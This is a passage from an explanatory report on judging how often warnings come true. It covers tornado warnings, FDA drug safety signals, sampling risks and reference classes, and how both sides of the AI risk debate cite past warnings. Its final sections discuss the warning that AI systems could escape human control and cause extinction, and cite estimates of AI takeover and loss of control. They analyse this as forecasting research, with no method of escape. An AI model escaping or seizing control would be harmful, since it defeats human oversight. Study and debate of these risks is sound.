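| Loss prevented if harm comes (L) | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Probability needed (C / L) | 5% | 1% |
| Actual probability of harm (*p*) | 30% | 0.15% |
| Cost of heeding 100 warnings | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Average loss prevented over 100 warnings | $3,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Worth heeding? | Yes | No |

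The electricity company wastes its money 70 times out of 100 and still comes out $2.5 million ahead, while the factory would lose $1.7 million. Better forecasts would not change the factory's decision, because even if every warning came true, the chance of a direct hit would be only 0.5%, half of what it needs to justify the expense. But a cheaper precaution, such as moving workers away from the windows, is worth taking if it costs $1,000 and prevents $1 million in losses, because it needs a probability of only 0.1%.

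The base rate is only one part of the decision. The company and the factory should respond differently to the same warning, even though it has the same chance of coming true for both. The factory also needs to multiply the base rate by the chance that a tornado in the area will hit its building, which is easy to forget.

Forecasters can also use the rule to choose a threshold by applying it to the extra warnings that a lower threshold would produce. In the earlier table of 1,000 storms, going from "more" evidence to "moderate" adds 17 true warnings and 97 false ones, so about 15% of the extra warnings are true. Going from "moderate" to "very little" adds 21 true and 249 false, or about 8%. If people typically need a 10% chance to make protection worthwhile, forecasters should make the first change but not the second. The average share of true warnings stays above 10% throughout, so forecasters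 could not use it to decide where to stop.

This assumes that the only harm from a false alarm is the wasted protection. If a false alarm also makes people less likely to heed the next warning, forecasters should count that harm too, which raises the best threshold. Forecasters could also publish a probability with each warning, as Mackie recommends, so that the electricity company and the factory could each apply its own threshold.

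Mackie also compares warnings to fire insurance, which isn't a mistake to buy just because the house doesn't burn down. The comparison is fair, but a careless forecaster could use it to defend any single failure. It becomes a sound defence when there are enough warnings to check whether the harm happens often enough to justify the precautions.

### Potential safety signals for medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also publishes its warnings before it knows whether they are right. *Radical transparency in post-market oversight of medicine safety*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, points out that trials of a new medicine are short and often leave out vulnerable groups such as elderly people. Some harms therefore become visible only once the medicine is on sale. The FDA receives more than two million reports of possible side effects a year, according to YubaNet. It searches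 these for *potential safety signals*, signs that a particular medicine may cause a particular harm.

A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish these signals every quarter. Each entry names the medicine, the possible risk and what the agency has done about it, and the agency updates the entry later. A signal is a reason to investigate and does not prove that the medicine caused the harm. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* (2026), another editorial, explains that the statistics behind signals reflect how people report side effects as much as the medicine itself. Publicity, for instance, may prompt more reports about a medicine that is no more dangerous than before.

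Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, counted all 603 signals published from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021, the FDA had reached a decision on 413 of them, taking action on 322 and deciding against action on 91.

The researchers then looked for other evidence about the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. The FDA had reached a decision on 76 of them, and relevant research had been published on 57 of those. For 17 of the 57, at least one study supported the FDA's decision. The Sentinel Initiative, the FDA's own system for studying medicines in use, had been used to assess only four of the signals, and none of its findings supported the agency's actions.

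| Measure | Signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Led to action, among decided signals | 322 of 413 | 78% |
| Led to action, if none of the undecided ones ever do | 322 of 603 | 53% |
| Led to action, if all the undecided ones eventually do | 512 of 603 | 85% |
| Decision supported by a published study, where relevant research existed | 17 of 57 | 30% |

The 78% in the first row is the share of signals the FDA acted on, not the share that were true. Of the 322 actions, 319 included a change to the medicine's label. A label change has few drawbacks, so by the cost-loss rule it may be worth making even if the harm is unlikely. If the FDA changed labels whenever it saw a 10% chance of serious harm, it could act on most signals even though most were false. It might also decline to act on a real side effect because it was mild or the label already mentioned it.

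The 30% in the last row is not the share of true warnings either, because the researchers were checking whether published studies agreed with the FDA's decision. A study that found no link could apparently support a decision not to act. A lack of support also doesn't show that a signal was false. About 70% of the publications they found were reports on individual patients or small groups of patients, which can rarely show that a medicine caused the harm. Dhodapkar and colleagues concluded that the FDA was either relying on unpublished evidence or needed to investigate signals more thoroughly.

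Nobody seems to have repeated the count for signals after 2019, though the FDA still publishes its lists. Some entries stay open for years. A possible drug interaction involving everolimus, a medicine used in cancer and transplant patients, appeared in the list for April to June 2022 and was still under evaluation in October 2025.

The FDA's lists give the exact denominator, the number of signals the agency published, but not how many of those signals were right. They also don't show how many side effects never produced a signal, so nobody can calculate a probability of detection for medicines the way the Weather Service does for tornadoes.

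### Why most warnings cannot be counted this way

Tornado warnings are unusually easy to score. A single agency issues about 3,000 a year in a standard form, so nobody has to search old newspapers for them or decide whether a vague remark was a prediction. Surveyors can usually establish within days whether a tornado occurred, and most people agree on what counts as one. With this many warnings, chance alone would move the measured base rate by less than two percentage points in either direction if the outcomes were independent, and somewhat more because tornadoes come in clusters.

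Drug signals are less frequent, at about 48 in a typical year, and take longer to resolve. The FDA had reached a decision on 93% of those at least three years old. The main difficulty is agreeing on the outcome, because a side effect often looks like an illness the patient might have had anyway.

Warnings of rare catastrophes lack nearly all these advantages. The century before 2017 had only four influenza pandemics, so even a complete record of pandemic warnings from that time would cover very few events. A forecast of climate damage may take decades to check. People still disagree about whether Baldwin's 1932 speech was right, though they agree on what happened in the war.

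Heeding a tornado warning also doesn't stop the tornado. People who take shelter may save their lives, but surveyors still find the damage and mark the warning as correct. Tornado records therefore avoid the problem of averted harm that arose with CFCs and Y2K.

Forecasters can also learn from frequent outcomes. The Weather Service changed its threshold after the 2011 tornadoes, and the next year's figures showed the effects on both false alarms and missed tornadoes. Someone who warns of a catastrophe that comes once a century, if at all, will probably never find out whether their threshold was too high or too low.

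## A random sample of risks and the design of a full count

No general register of disaster warnings exists, so a researcher who wants to count them has to build the list first. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) did something similar in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* to settle an argument about whether Europe regulates risks more cautiously than the United States. They compiled a list of nearly 3,000 risks and drew 100 at random, whereas most earlier writers had compared a few well-known cases.

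The researchers looked for every study of risk perception and every risk-ranking exercise published in Europe or the United States since 1970. They found 403 lists with 11,992 entries. They removed entries about other parts of the world, along with some that were too vague to study ("lifestyle") or barely risks (a friend who does not appreciate a gift). After they merged duplicates, 2,878 risks remained.

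Merging required many decisions. "Policework" and "being a policeman" obviously belonged together. The researchers also combined nuclear power plants, accidents at those plants and radiation from them into one risk, but kept nuclear waste separate. These choices affect the sample because a hazard that is listed under ten names has ten times the chance of being drawn as one listed once.

Hammitt and colleagues then compared European and American rules on each of the 100 risks for every year from 1970 to 2004. They gave each risk a yearly score of +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. The average over all risks and years was −0.02, or +0.04 when they gave less weight to scores they were unsure of. Neither average differed significantly from zero.

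| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or more complicated | 12 |

The 33 ties include 12 risks for which the researchers found no information about regulation on either side. Two researchers scored every risk separately before agreeing on a final score. When they suspected that European rules existed but could not find them, one recorded a tie and the other recorded the United States as stricter. Largely for this reason, their averages differed by about 0.1, roughly as much as the average score changed over the 35 years. Both still found the same slight movement towards Europe after 1990.

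### The dispute with Vogel

The political scientist David Vogel had reached a much bolder conclusion from prominent cases. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary in The Regulatory Review of his book of the same name, he argues that American rules tended to be stricter until about 1990 and that European rules have tended to be stricter since. His examples of European strictness include limits on genetically modified crops, a ban on beef and milk hormones, and a broad law on chemical safety. He attributes the change to greater public alarm in Europe, growing party conflict in America, and American procedures that required stronger evidence before regulators could act.

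In 2013 a law journal published a review of Vogel's book and one by the other group. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, compared scholars who pick a few cases to the blind men in the parable, who each touch one part of an elephant and reach a different conclusion about the whole animal. The two books agreed about nearly every case they both covered, including beef hormones, genetically modified food and climate change. The exception was mad cow disease, where Wiener and colleagues gave weight to America's strict rules on blood donors. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the two sides' choice of cases.

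Vogel accepted this but defended his choice. According to his opponents, he said he had meant to cover only important health and safety risks caused by businesses. In *A more Sophisticated Understanding of the Politics of Precaution*, Vogel (2013) also suggested that the random sample would show a larger shift towards Europe if risks were weighted by importance.

Wiener and colleagues checked the first point. They judged that businesses caused at least 80 of their 100 risks, directly or indirectly. Five of the 80 (6%) had gone from stricter American rules to stricter European ones, compared with 5% of the full sample. This is useful evidence, but they sorted the risks after the argument had begun and already knew the scores. They also counted only complete reversals. Vogel's more general claim, that Europe became relatively stricter, fits 21 risks in the sample, while 14 moved the other way.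 That difference could be chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten if each of the 35 risks were equally likely to move in either direction.

The point about importance is harder to dismiss, because tobacco alone kills more people than hundreds of lesser hazards combined. Wiener and colleagues nonetheless thought it very implausible that a few risks could outweigh all the rest. Their better answer was that regulation of tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, arguably the two deadliest risks in either book, had shifted towards greater American strictness. To test Vogel's claim properly, someone would have to list the important business risks by a fixed rule and sample them at random.

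The same problem would affect a count of warnings. A simple random sample would be mostly minor warnings, since there are more of them, and might contain no warnings of worldwide catastrophe. Researchers interested in catastrophes should sample warnings of them separately and at a higher rate.

### From risks to warnings

Hammitt and colleagues measured how strictly governments regulated each risk. They did not try to establish whether the risk was real or when people first became aware of it. Recording whether each risk was real would not turn their list into a list of warnings, because many entries, such as car crashes, are dangers that nobody disputes. But their method could be adapted to produce a *full count* or a random sample from one. A full count lists every warning in a defined field and period, with the outcome of each.

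The researcher would need a sampling frame, such as every issue of a newspaper from the 1950s or every letter to a regulator over a fixed period. The newspaper would be suitable because its editors could not have known which warnings would come true by the 1980s. Lawless's list of 200 public alarms was fairly close to such a frame. Hammitt and colleagues decided against using news coverage because it would have missed risks that had attracted little attention. A newspaper frame would also miss warnings that had attracted little attention.

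Researchers also need a rule for what counts as one warning. In *Newswire*, Silcock, Arora and colleagues assembled 2.7 million American news agency articles from 1878 to 1977, which newspapers had reproduced 32 times each on average. Suppose ten warnings appeared in such articles, and newspapers printed the two true ones 50 times each and the eight false ones 5 times each. A researcher who counted every printed copy would find 100 true warnings and 40 false ones, a success rate of 71% instead of 20%.

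One sensible rule is to count each combination of activity and predicted harm once, from its first appearance in the frame. Ehrlich's repeated forecasts of famine would then count as one entry. A researcher judging how far to trust individual forecasters would instead need one entry per forecaster.

The count should exclude trivial and vague warnings, using criteria fixed in advance. For example, a warning might have to name an activity and predict at least 100 deaths. The researcher also has to decide how much of the predicted harm must occur for a warning to count as true, a decision that matters a lot, as Baldwin's speech showed.

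Many warnings have no deadline, so the researcher has to supply one. With a 30-year deadline, a count made in 2026 could include only warnings published by 1996. A 10-year deadline would allow warnings published as late as 2016, but would wrongly score many warnings about slow hazards, such as asbestos, as false alarms. It is probably best to report results for several deadlines.

Researchers should work blind where they can. One team could select the warnings and record their features using only documents from the time. A second team could investigate each hazard without learning who gave the warning or how confident they sounded. Both teams would need a written rule for missing information, or they would disagree as the two scorers of the 100 risks did.

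Undecided warnings and averted harms need separate categories. For example, a sample of 250 warnings might contain 50 that came true, 120 false alarms, 20 averted harms and 60 undecided cases.

| Treatment of the difficult cases | Calculation | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Count none of them as true | 50 / 250 | 20% |
| Leave them all out | 50 / 170 | 29% |
| Count averted harms as true and leave out undecided cases | 70 / 190 | 37% |
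| Count all of them as true | 130 / 250 | 52% |

A sample of about 250 is large enough to estimate a true rate of 20% to within five percentage points, if chance is the only source of error. In this example, the result changes by 32 points depending on how difficult cases are treated. Publishing the four categories separately would let readers calculate the rate themselves.

### Estimating the warnings that no list contains

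Even without a complete frame, researchers can use two incomplete lists to help estimate how many warnings are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose that one list of warnings has 60 entries, another has 50, and 15 appear on both. The second compiler found 15 of the 60 warnings on the first list, or a quarter. If that compiler was equally good at finding all other warnings, the 50 entries on the second list are a quarter of the total, which must be about 200. In general,

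estimated total = (entries on first list × entries on second list) / entries on both

The two lists contain 95 different warnings between them (60 + 50 − 15), so about 105 are missing from both.

This works only if appearing on the first list does not affect a warning's chance of appearing on the second. Compilers who copy from each other break that condition. If the second compiler had copied another 10 entries from the first list, the second list would have 60 entries and the overlap would be 25. The estimate would fall to 60 × 60 / 25 = 144, and the number of missing warnings would appear to be 49 instead of 105, although nobody had found any new warnings. In an extreme example, Perry and Eagle Forum list the same 18 failed Earth Day predictions, so the formula would imply that no others existed.

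Compilers can also depend on each other without copying directly. Two newspapers may carry the same warning because both bought it from a news agency, and two historians may remember the same famous cases. Hammitt and colleagues noted that some of their 403 risk lists were reprints of others, so the overlap between those lists would be a poor guide to how many risks were missing. Lists with opposite purposes instead make the estimated total far too high, because a collection of vindicated warnings and a collection of failed ones will hardly overlap.

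If both compilers accepted true and false warnings alike, the researcher can apply the formula to each kind separately. Here are the same lists with invented outcomes.

| | True warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 40 | 20 |
| On the second list | 30 | 20 |
| On both | 12 | 3 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 133 |

The estimated totals imply that 43% of warnings come true, whereas the lists alone, with 58 different true warnings and 37 false alarms, would suggest 61%. The second compiler found 30% of the true warnings on the first list but only 15% of the false ones, and the calculation corrects for this difference in memorability. The estimated total number of warnings also rises from 200 to 233, because the single calculation wrongly assumed that all warnings were equally easy to find.

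Overlapping lists could therefore, in principle, be used to estimate the ratio of true warnings to false alarms despite selective memory, but the estimate would be very rough with so few cases. If two false alarms appeared on both lists instead of three, the estimated number of false alarms would be 200 and the share of warnings that came true would be 33%. With five, the estimates would be 80 and 56%. The method also cannot detect warnings that had no chance of getting onto either list, such as a memo that an engineer's employer destroyed.

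### Searching the archives

Counting by hand is slow. One full-time researcher and six part-time assistants took about a year to assemble Hammitt and colleagues' list, and two full-time assistants spent another year categorizing the risks and scoring the sample.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) was a much quicker search for cases in which someone tried to prevent a severe problem a decade or more ahead. It used internet searches, suggestions from friends and colleagues, and a reward for good leads. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 cases and scored them on criteria such as severity, novelty and how far in advance people acted. The cases included Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about resistance to penicillin, but also *The Population Bomb* and preparations for religious apocalypses, so they were not limited to successes. The survey cannot provide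 a base rate for warnings, because people suggested cases they remembered and the survey scored how early and difficult each action was. AI Impacts described its ratings as highly subjective and uncertain.

Language models could do much of the reading. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, describes using one to grade how well people on Hacker News, a technology forum, had foreseen the future. He graded the discussions of the 30 articles on each of the 31 front pages from December 2015 and published the results on his site *HN Time Capsule* (2025). The 930 model calls cost about $60. At that price, grading 10,000 articles would cost roughly $650.

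Karpathy chose the discussions by date, so nobody had picked them for being right or wrong. This gives him a better sampling frame than most published lists of warnings have. But the model looked up what had happened and graded the comments in the same step, which risks hindsight bias. Also, most forum comments are not warnings of serious harm. The Economist has also used AI to audit the predictions in its own leading articles, which are a similarly well-defined frame.

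Much larger archives are becoming searchable. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) describes how researchers turned 1,473,635 scanned newspaper images from the Boston Public Library into machine-readable text. A model could search such a collection for warnings, but people would have to check what it missed. Suppose it searches 100,000 articles and finds 300 genuine warnings, and readers then find four more in a random sample of 2,000 rejected articles. That rate, one in 500, implies that the model missed about 200 warnings in total. If the model detected famous, vindicated warnings more easily than forgotten ones, the count would reproduce the bias it was meant to avoid.

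Keeping a model from knowing the outcome is difficult. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of test environments for AI forecasters, has a search tool that blocks articles published after a chosen date. A similar tool could stop a model from looking up how an old warning ended, but the model may already have learned the answer in training. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev developed a way to check for such knowledge when economists test models on forecasts of past events. A model trained only on text from before the warning would avoid the problem. Researchers could also remove names and dates from the documents, but a model would probably still recognise a warning about leaded petrol.

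### Which class does a new warning belong to?

Even a perfect count would leave the *reference class problem*, which arises when correct base rates give different probabilities for the same warning. Suppose that a university toxicologist warns that a new pesticide causes cancer, and that 60% of past warnings from university scientists came true, 40% of those about pesticides and 20% of those about cancer. No earlier warning had all three features, so the records give no rate for the combination.

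Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other theories of probability face versions of it, unless they are too empty to guide decisions. He proposes that every probability is relative to some condition. The warning then has a 60% probability of coming true given that a university scientist made it and 20% given that it concerns cancer, and the two statements do not conflict. Hájek concedes that this does not settle which figure to act on.

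The traditional advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Warnings from university scientists that a pesticide causes cancer would be a better class than any of the three above, but only if there were enough of them. A class can also be narrowed further and further, until its description fits only the new warning.

Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, argues that the rate in a narrow class can often be estimated from the rate in a broader one. If 40% of pesticide warnings came true and we have no reason to think that those from universities were unusual, 40% is a reasonable estimate for them too. This helps when one class lies inside another, but it is less helpful here because we have reason to think that university warnings are unusual, and the rate for cancer warnings points the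 other way.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate such a conflict with a rodeo. Only 10 of the 1,000 people there paid, including nine of the ten Boy Scouts and two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout, so the chance that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is classed as an attendee, a Scout or a Canadian. Roth and Tolbert present this as a case with no clear answer, but Alfred must have paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so one of them must have been both a Scout and a Canadian. Details about how classes overlap can therefore be worth collecting, although they will seldom settle a question so completely.

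Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions and can check them. Suppose that one statistical model judges warnings mainly by who made them and another mainly by the type of harm. A researcher collects the past warnings to which the first model gave a much higher probability than the second. If the first model gave them 60% on average, the second gave them 20%, and 30% came true, both were wrong, but the first was further off. The researcher corrects the models on those cases and looks for the next group on which they disagree. Each correction makes at least one model more accurate, and eventually the two rarely differ by much.

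This takes a lot of data. In Roth and Tolbert's example, two fairly accurate models need up to roughly 34,000 cases to agree within five percentage points on 95% of predictions. The Weather Service issues that many tornado warnings in about 11 years, but no collection of disaster warnings is nearly that large. The method also cannot establish the probability for one particular warning.

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, which covers catastrophes and not warnings about them, argues that a base rate helps to identify which differences between the past and the present matter. This responds to the stronger objection that the present is too different from the past for any base rate to be useful. For example, a technology gives more reason for concern if it shares features with past causes of catastrophe, such as epidemics or wars.

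A regulator often does not need to choose a single class. Under the cost-loss rule, a cheap precaution against the new pesticide, such as gloves for farm workers, might be worthwhile at any probability above 5%. The lowest of the three rates is 20%, so the gloves are justified whichever class is right. If a ban made sense only above 50%, just one of the three classes would justify it. In that case, the regulator would probably learn more by testing the pesticide than by looking for a better class.

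## How both sides of the AI risk debate use past warnings

People who argue about AI also have to choose a class of past cases, and they usually choose one that supports their side. They disagree about whether AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. Clarke and Eddy included this warning in their 2017 list. AI has become far more capable since then, but both sides still rely heavily on a few old stories.

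### Fears of harmless technologies

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic. He pointed readers to the Pessimists Archive for examples and called the fear of AI another such panic.

Andreessen accepted that many technologies had led to bad outcomes and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. But he did not list those outcomes alongside the panics. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a technology's harmful effects and, if so, where those people were in the archive.

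Later that month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument at a public debate in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, who supported it, said AI was unprecedented because it might design improved copies of itself. LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier. He cited the Pessimists Archive too, along with Socrates' fear that writing would weaken memory, the Catholic Church's opposition to the printing press, and the belief that train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres per hour.

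The usual reply is that such lists suffer from survivorship bias. Writing, printing and trains are listed because people still use them and consider them safe enough. LeCun's argument depends on the premise that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies. His examples support only the narrower claim that people overestimated the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe. Applying that claim to AI requires already knowing that AI is safe.

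Most technologies may turn out to be safe, and a defender could answer that a complete list would therefore look much the same. But many harmless inventions never attracted a serious warning. Of the 31 health warnings that Mazur studied, 18 were true.

The examples also match the AI warning poorly, because hardly any of them concerned the end of the world. In late 2024 the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would be the end of the world. Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of trains drove some passengers mad, but they were not predicting extinction. Fears about electricity were partly justified. In 1889 New Yorkers watched a telegraph worker, John Feeks, die among the city's overhead wires, and many demanded that companies bury the wires. The fact that humanity survived trains and electricity is therefore no evidence that people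 predict extinction too often.

### A story about coffee and a story about physics

In 2024, people on social media cited old fears of coffee as a reason not to worry about AI. Critics replied that people had worried too little about tobacco, the painkiller OxyContin and al-Qaeda. Nobody had denied that warnings can be wrong, so a single false alarm added little to the argument.

People who warn about AI also use single stories. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who considers advanced AI dangerous, likes to tell how in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell tells the story to caution experts against calling superintelligent AI impossible.

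One critic of the coffee argument admitted to having liked the Rutherford story without noticing that it had the same flaw. Experts have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines. The story can refute someone who is absolutely certain that superintelligence will never exist, but few people are that certain. Similarly, a lottery winner proves that people can win but gives no one else a reason to expect to.

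The value of either story as evidence also depends on how the speaker found it, as with the Russian tanks discussed earlier. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that 50% or 90% of all warnings are false. If an old warning drawn at random turns out to be false, the listener should become 64% confident in the higher figure. If the speaker went looking for a false alarm, as people who bring up coffee in an argument about AI probably did, the listener should stay at 50% confidence, because anyone who looks will find one in either case.

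The coffee story may be shorthand for a better rule, such as distrusting people who profit when others believe their warnings. Andreessen applied a version of this rule when he suspected AI companies of asking for regulation to keep out competitors. A researcher could test the rule as Mazur tested the sources of health warnings, but the coffee story is not such a test. The rule also applies to reassurances, including Andreessen's, because his firm invests in AI.

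### Whether the old warnings were wrong

In October 2025 some participants in the debate began arguing that many of the mocked warnings had come true by the standards of the people who made them. Two of LeCun's own examples fit this argument well. People who can write things down do memorize less, as Socrates feared, and printing did weaken the Church's control over doctrine.

Critics objected that this was cherry-picking in the other direction. Some opponents of gay marriage wrongly predicted that it would lead to legal bestiality, and some parents wrongly thought that Dungeons & Dragons would turn children into satanists. A prediction can also be right about a trend and wrong about its cause. Gay marriage became legal after attitudes to sex had changed a great deal, so it cannot have caused all the later changes that its opponents disliked.

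In the AI debate, the most important objection is that a decline in values is a different kind of harm from mass death. Even if every complaint about lost piety and poor memories were accurate, we could infer little from them about how often warnings of extinction come true.

Scoring past warnings also requires deciding whose values define harm. The Church correctly predicted that printing would weaken its control, but most people today do not think that was a harm, so the prediction does not count as a warning that came true. Scoring each warning by its author's values would avoid imposing modern opinions on the past, but nearly every social change would then count as a disaster for somebody.

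### Lists of failed prophets in 2026

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Critics quickly listed people who had predicted disaster before him. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) groups Coxon with Paul Ehrlich, President Jimmy Carter and the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

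Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation clearly failed. Carter's and Thunberg's warnings are weaker examples. Carter said in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade, but he was assuming that consumption would keep growing by 5% a year. The sentence quoted from Thunberg sets a five-year deadline for abandoning fossil fuels but gives no date for extinction. The editorial also shortens Coxon's statement in its opening, turning a report of what AI developers believe into a claim that AI can kill us all.

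The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, uses a more consistent set of cases. Nearly all are predictions by eminent people that war would destroy civilization or that another world war was coming. H. G. Wells thought the end of all life was close and unavoidable, and in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau said the world was heading inescapably for nuclear war. Mueller includes Baldwin's 1932 forecast, although Baldwin was right about the bombing of cities.

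These forecasters were nearly certain, whereas the AI warning that Mueller discusses gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. The failure of a near-certain forecast is good reason to trust the forecaster less. But if a 10% forecast is accurate, the disaster still has a 90% chance of not happening, and with ten independent forecasts like it, there is about a 35% chance that none of the disasters happen. Mueller's cases are therefore better evidence against confident pundits than against people who estimate a modest risk.

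Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalls newspaper warnings from the 1940s that the computer would soon become a monster in control of humanity. The timing was wrong, but whether machines could ever take control is still disputed, so counting this warning as a complete failure assumes that they cannot. Kitson also mentions "grey goo", an imagined swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves and consume everything. Nobody has built such machines, so the absence of harm from them is little evidence that new technology is safe.

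The forecasting record of the person giving a warning is more relevant than Paul Ehrlich's failed famine forecasts. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) cites a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about its dangers. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists. This mistake is a reason to expect AI advances to come later than Hinton predicts, but it is much weaker evidence that powerful AI would be safe.

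Some opponents of the AI industry also make lists. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign Pull The Plug, groups warnings of extinction with failed promises, such as Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would disappear within two years. Jones thinks executives issue frightening predictions to make their products look powerful, and that this distracts from everyday harms such as copyright theft. The list gives some reason to doubt the industry's claims about its own technology, but it doesn't show how often warnings fail, because most of its clearest failures are promises.

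People who take the AI warning seriously choose convenient comparisons too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* compares the arrival of ChatGPT to the sea drawing back before a tsunami, while most people on the beach carry on as usual. The comparison shows how a calm present can precede a disaster. But the sea also draws back at every low tide, so the comparison fits only if a disaster is in fact coming.

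### Have AI safety advocates already raised false alarms?

A narrower accusation is that people worried about AI have already raised false alarms about particular models. The journalist Kevin Roose said in late 2024 that some people were discounting the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending.

One defender of AI risk warnings asked on social media for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had failed, and received none that qualified. The best-known public statements of 2023, a letter calling for a six-month pause and a short statement about the risk of extinction, gave no dates. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them already sympathetic, so it was not a thorough search.

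The replies did include some questionable alarms. In 2023 the nonprofit The Future Society proposed strict controls on models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, although Meta had already released a model above that level. Another complaint was about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back for several months in 2019 because people might use it to spread misinformation.

Defenders call these cases precautions and say they were never predictions. That is a fair reply to the charge that someone predicted a catastrophe by a specific date. But this report also counts a claim that something *may* cause serious harm as a warning. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 later in 2019 and no serious harm followed, so its warning about that model was probably a false alarm. The delay may still have been sensible, because it had few downsides.

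The safe release of many models is evidence about the risk those models posed. If each of 20 releases had carried a 20% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 20 would have been only about 1%. If each had carried a 1% chance, it would have been 82%. The record is strong evidence against the view that these models were extremely dangerous, but only slight evidence against the view that they posed a small risk. It is also weak evidence about much more capable systems, which the main warning is about.

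Some warnings have deadlines that have not yet passed. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast false before 2043. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who gave humanity a year or two to decide whether to replace itself with machines. That period ends by 2027, but the deadline is for a decision, so if no disaster has occurred by then, Aguirre could still say that people had missed their chance to prevent one. The defender who asked for failed predictions set a clearer test in early 2025, conceding that the charge of crying wolf would be fair if AI capable of overpowering humanity did not appear within ten years.

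In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that claims of imminent AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, made AI companies more powerful than they deserved to be and drowned out calmer predictions. He also wants much more work on AI safety. Nobody has measured the effect of these claims as Simmons and Sutter did for tornado warnings, so its size is a matter of opinion.

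### Comparing many reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), an early attempt to do better, Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for estimating the chance that AI more capable than people would cause human extinction. The table shows the chance each class implies over a 50-year period.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
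| A new species far more intelligent than the others | Share of other species that die out as a result | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions of the past | Chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other suggested causes of extinction, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

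Freitas-Groff combined the reference classes in different ways and estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 0.01% and about 17%, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. The same analysis estimated that AI would end up controlling between 5% and 60% of the resources people now have. On these figures, a large loss of control is much more likely than extinction.

None of the classes consists of warnings. The nearest is the class of threatening inventions, none of which has caused human extinction. When an outcome has never happened, the estimate depends heavily on what the researcher assumed before looking at the record. Freitas-Groff's starting assumption leads to this formula, where *n* is the number of threatening inventions so far:

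estimated risk = 0.5 / (*n* + 1)

The lowest figure in that row, 0.6%, comes from counting 81 separate inventions, and the highest, 6.3%, comes from counting about seven broad categories of invention. The choice of unit therefore changes the answer tenfold, much as it can change the share of warnings that came true. Starting instead from the assumption that every level of risk is equally likely would give 1 / (*n* + 2) and nearly double both figures. The record is also subject to observer selection.

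Freitas-Groff called the work rough and advised readers not to treat its figures as final. Some of the arithmetic needs checking, because the summary's average for AI's future share of the economy (30.5%) is below the lowest estimate (34.3%).

Critics call this method "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep citing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Most of these classes do not support odds of extinction above 50%, so someone who thinks extinction is likely needs further arguments. Someone who puts the risk near zero has to explain why the effect of humans on other species is a bad comparison.

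### Scores for forecasts about AI

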